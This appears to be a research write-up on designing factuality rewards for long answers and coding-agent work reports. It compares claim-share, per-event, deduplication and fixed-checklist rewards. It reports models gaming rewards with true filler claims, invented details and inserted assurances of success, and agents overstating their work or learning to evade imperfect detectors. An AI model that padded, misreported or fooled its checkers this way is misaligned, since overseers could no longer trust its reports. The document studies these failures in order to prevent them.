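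A model in an early experiment was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term solved much of the problem for these long answers, but it would be less effective for short work reports. In an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, seven filler claims raise the first term from 0.73 to 0.77, a gain of 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 that the answer could lose on relevance. In the invented report, seven filler claims raise the first term from 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 to 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82, a gain of 0.32, which is more than three times the relevance bonus.

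Adding one to the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also creates another incentive to pad. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at the same precision, an answer with more claims gets a higher reward. A completely true report with three claims scores 0.75, and one with ten scores 0.91, so even an honest agent gains by adding filler.

In their reproduction of this method, Amatya and colleagues counted the claims in each biography that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. The reward rose with the number of these filler claims, and 36% of the biographies contained at least one. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. The checker credited claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when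 designing gardens."

These results show that the reward favours filler, but they don't show that the training produced the filler. The 36% figure is at the low end of the range for the methods that produced long answers, which goes up to about 46%. The training run was also very short, and its average reward hardly changed. The Diego Suarez answer came from an earlier run that left out the relevance term, although the reward rose with filler in both runs.

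Amatya and colleagues found that automatic labels weren't reliable enough to safely remove irrelevant claims before scoring. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, 99% of the claims the model kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A filter like this could deny an agent credit for mentioning a skipped test.

### Weighting claims in *Baichuan-M3*

*Baichuan-M3* reports the same two problems. A model could lower its measured error rate by adding true statements of little value ("redundancy-induced dilution"), or avoid penalties by saying less ("penalty-induced conservatism"). The paper changes the reward in three steps.

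First, software groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Each remaining claim k then gets a weight wₖ, equal to its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The factual penalty is

R_fact = −Σ wₖbₖ ÷ (Σ wₖ + ε)

where bₖ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the system multiplies this penalty by a factor that depends on how well the answer did the medical task. The factor is close to 0 for task scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95.

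Training with the factual reward lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a plain penalty on the share of false claims also reduced errors but badly damaged medical reasoning. These results are encouraging, but the second comparison changed the grouping, the weights and the task-dependent factor together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

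The formula doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad. Grouping prevents padding by repetition, but distinct filler claims still count in the denominator. The weights measure similarity to the answer's own sentences, so a filler claim with a sentence to itself gets a high weight. If all the claims in the invented report had a weight of 1, adding seven distinct filler claims would reduce the penalty from about 0.33 to 0.10.

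The task-dependent factor would be a serious mistake in a reward for work reports, because it would almost eliminate the penalty for false claims when the task has failed, which is when a coding agent has the strongest reason to misreport its work. For the medical model, the factor allows it to learn to give good answers before false claims reduce its reward much.

### A fixed weight for each event

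One way to limit the effect of claim count is to give each event unit the same weight and divide that weight among its parts. The invented report has two units, so the tests and the docs each count for half, and filler about the docs can no longer make up for a false claim about the tests. If the docs unit is fully true and the tests unit has a true act but a false outcome, the tests unit earns half its weight and the report scores 75%.

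Filler about the tests can still raise the score. If the report makes one claim for each of the twelve tests, eleven of the twelve parts are true, and the report scores 96%. Under a strict rule, where a unit fails if any necessary part fails, the report scores 50% in both cases.

The agent could still pad the report with whole events. Adding seven actions like "I opened the README" and "I listed the files" would raise the strict score from 1 of 2 to 8 of 9, or 89%. So if events are weighted equally, there also has to be a limit on which events count.

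Sharing a unit's weight equally among its claims also causes trouble when one detail of a large event matters more than the rest. Suppose a report has five equally weighted units, one of which says that the agent backed up the payments database, copied its tables, switched the app to the new copy and checked the row counts. The agent did all of this except the backup. The false claim lowers the score by a quarter of a fifth, or 5%, even though a user who believes it might delete the old database.

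Making the backup a necessary part of the unit raises the penalty to 20%, but a false claim about a renamed variable could carry the same penalty. To do better, someone has to decide which claims have serious consequences and give them more weight. If they decide after reading the report, the weights may depend on which error they noticed. A strict unit also gives the agent little reason to stop at one falsehood, because further false details about the same event add no penalty.

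### Merging duplicates

Merging repeated claims stops an agent from earning or losing credit twice for the same statement.

Merging similar claims takes extra computation and produces some wrong merges. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for 10 claims and 1,081 for 47. *Baichuan-M3* also reports that reusing verdicts for claims with similar meanings cut external searches by about 85%, but warns that the system may treat claims with slightly different drug doses as equivalent. In a work report, such a system could merge "the API timeout is 30 seconds" with "the worker timeout is 60 seconds". If one is false and the system keeps only the other, the false claim goes unchecked.

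Before merging two claims, a splitter should check that they agree on the object, the version of the code and every number. This leaves some duplicates, but a duplicate usually does less harm than an error lost in a merge. Even perfect merging would not remove filler claims that differ from one another.

### A list fixed before the report is read

A list of required items fixes the score's denominator in advance. In the invented case, the user asked for passing tests and accurate docs. If the score covers only what the report says about those two items, descriptions of the test folder can't raise it.

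Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models with lists of this kind. Two language models wrote the points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merged their lists and removed duplicates. Some points were required and others optional. If an answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage score is

0.8 × r ÷ R, if any required point is missing

0.8 + 0.2 × o ÷ O, if all the required points are present

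If there are no optional points, complete coverage scores 0.8. An answer therefore can't make up for a missing requirement by adding optional material.

Rewarding Qwen3-4B for coverage alone raised its claims per answer from 16.0 to 36.0 and lowered the share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to 9.7%. The model covered more points, but its reward did not depend on getting them right. A mixed reward, with a weight of 0.5 on full support, 0.4 on coverage and 0.1 on relevance, raised the share of fully supported answers to 27.3% and coverage from 0.459 to 0.499. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a checklist prepared in advance with a reward for truthful claims.

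For work reports, the items have to check whether the report describes the work accurately. An item such as "the report correctly states the condition of the twelve tests" gives full credit to an agent that fixed eleven and disclosed that it skipped one. If the item were "all twelve tests pass", the same agent would lose credit for admitting that one doesn't, and the reporting reward would become a second reward for finishing the task.

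Someone has to write the list for every task. The reward also needs a separate penalty for false claims outside the list, or an agent could falsely report making a backup the user never requested and lose nothing. True claims outside the list can receive neither reward nor penalty, but an agent might then stop mentioning useful discoveries. Adding a few optional items to the list, such as newly found risks that affect the user's decision, would reduce that problem.

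Fixed lists can also become predictable. *Baichuan-M3* reports that in its developers' earlier work, criteria were written from the question alone, and the model learned to get high scores with long answers, defensive templates and invented details. *Baichuan-M3* now adds criteria for common faults in the model's past answers, once experts approve them, and retires criteria that the model consistently meets. A reward for work reports could be updated the same way between training rounds, as long as the list stays fixed while reports on the same task are being compared.

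### Testing a reward with three reports

The test that Yang and colleagues propose, with an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work, can show which of these rewards tell the three apart. For the invented case, the reports could be:

- Overstated: "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs."
- Faithful: "I fixed eleven of the twelve failing tests and updated the docs. I couldn't fix the twelfth, so I told the test runner to skip it."
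- Over-hedged: "I worked on the failing tests and the docs, but some problems may remain."

If the act and the outcome count as separate claims for the tests, the overstated report has two true claims and one false one. The faithful report has five true claims: the code edits, the eleven passing tests, the updated docs, the failure to fix the twelfth test, and the skip. The over-hedged report has two true claims: that the agent worked on the tests and that it worked on the docs. The table also includes a version of the overstated report padded with seven filler claims.

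The last column uses the list of two required items. For each item, a correct statement of its condition earns 1, silence or vagueness earns 0, and a false statement earns −2. The score is the average over the two items.

| Report | Share | Points | All-or-nothing | Required items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Overstated and padded | 0.90 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Faithful | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
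| Over-hedged | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The share reward and the all-or-nothing reward give the over-hedged report the same score as the faithful one. The points reward separates those two but ranks the padded false report first. Only the required-items reward ranks the faithful report first, the over-hedged one next and the false ones last, and padding doesn't raise the score. That order depends on the penalty for a false statement. If it were only 1 point, the overstated and over-hedged reports would tie at 0.

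A reward that passes this test can still fail in training if the checker makes mistakes. FaithDetector, for example, misses about 13% of unfaithful claims. Those misses may be scattered at first, but training would favour any wording that makes them more common. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicts the results of tool calls learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from a language-model judge rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate.

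A separate checker can help expose this. For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used a different version of their claim checker and a stronger judge than in training. They acknowledge that their model could still have adapted to quirks of the checking method, and no people verified the results. People could regularly read a sample of the work reports that passed the training checker, alongside the agents' trajectories. They could also track the number of claims per report. If it keeps rising while the agents do the same amount of work, the agents are probably padding their reports.
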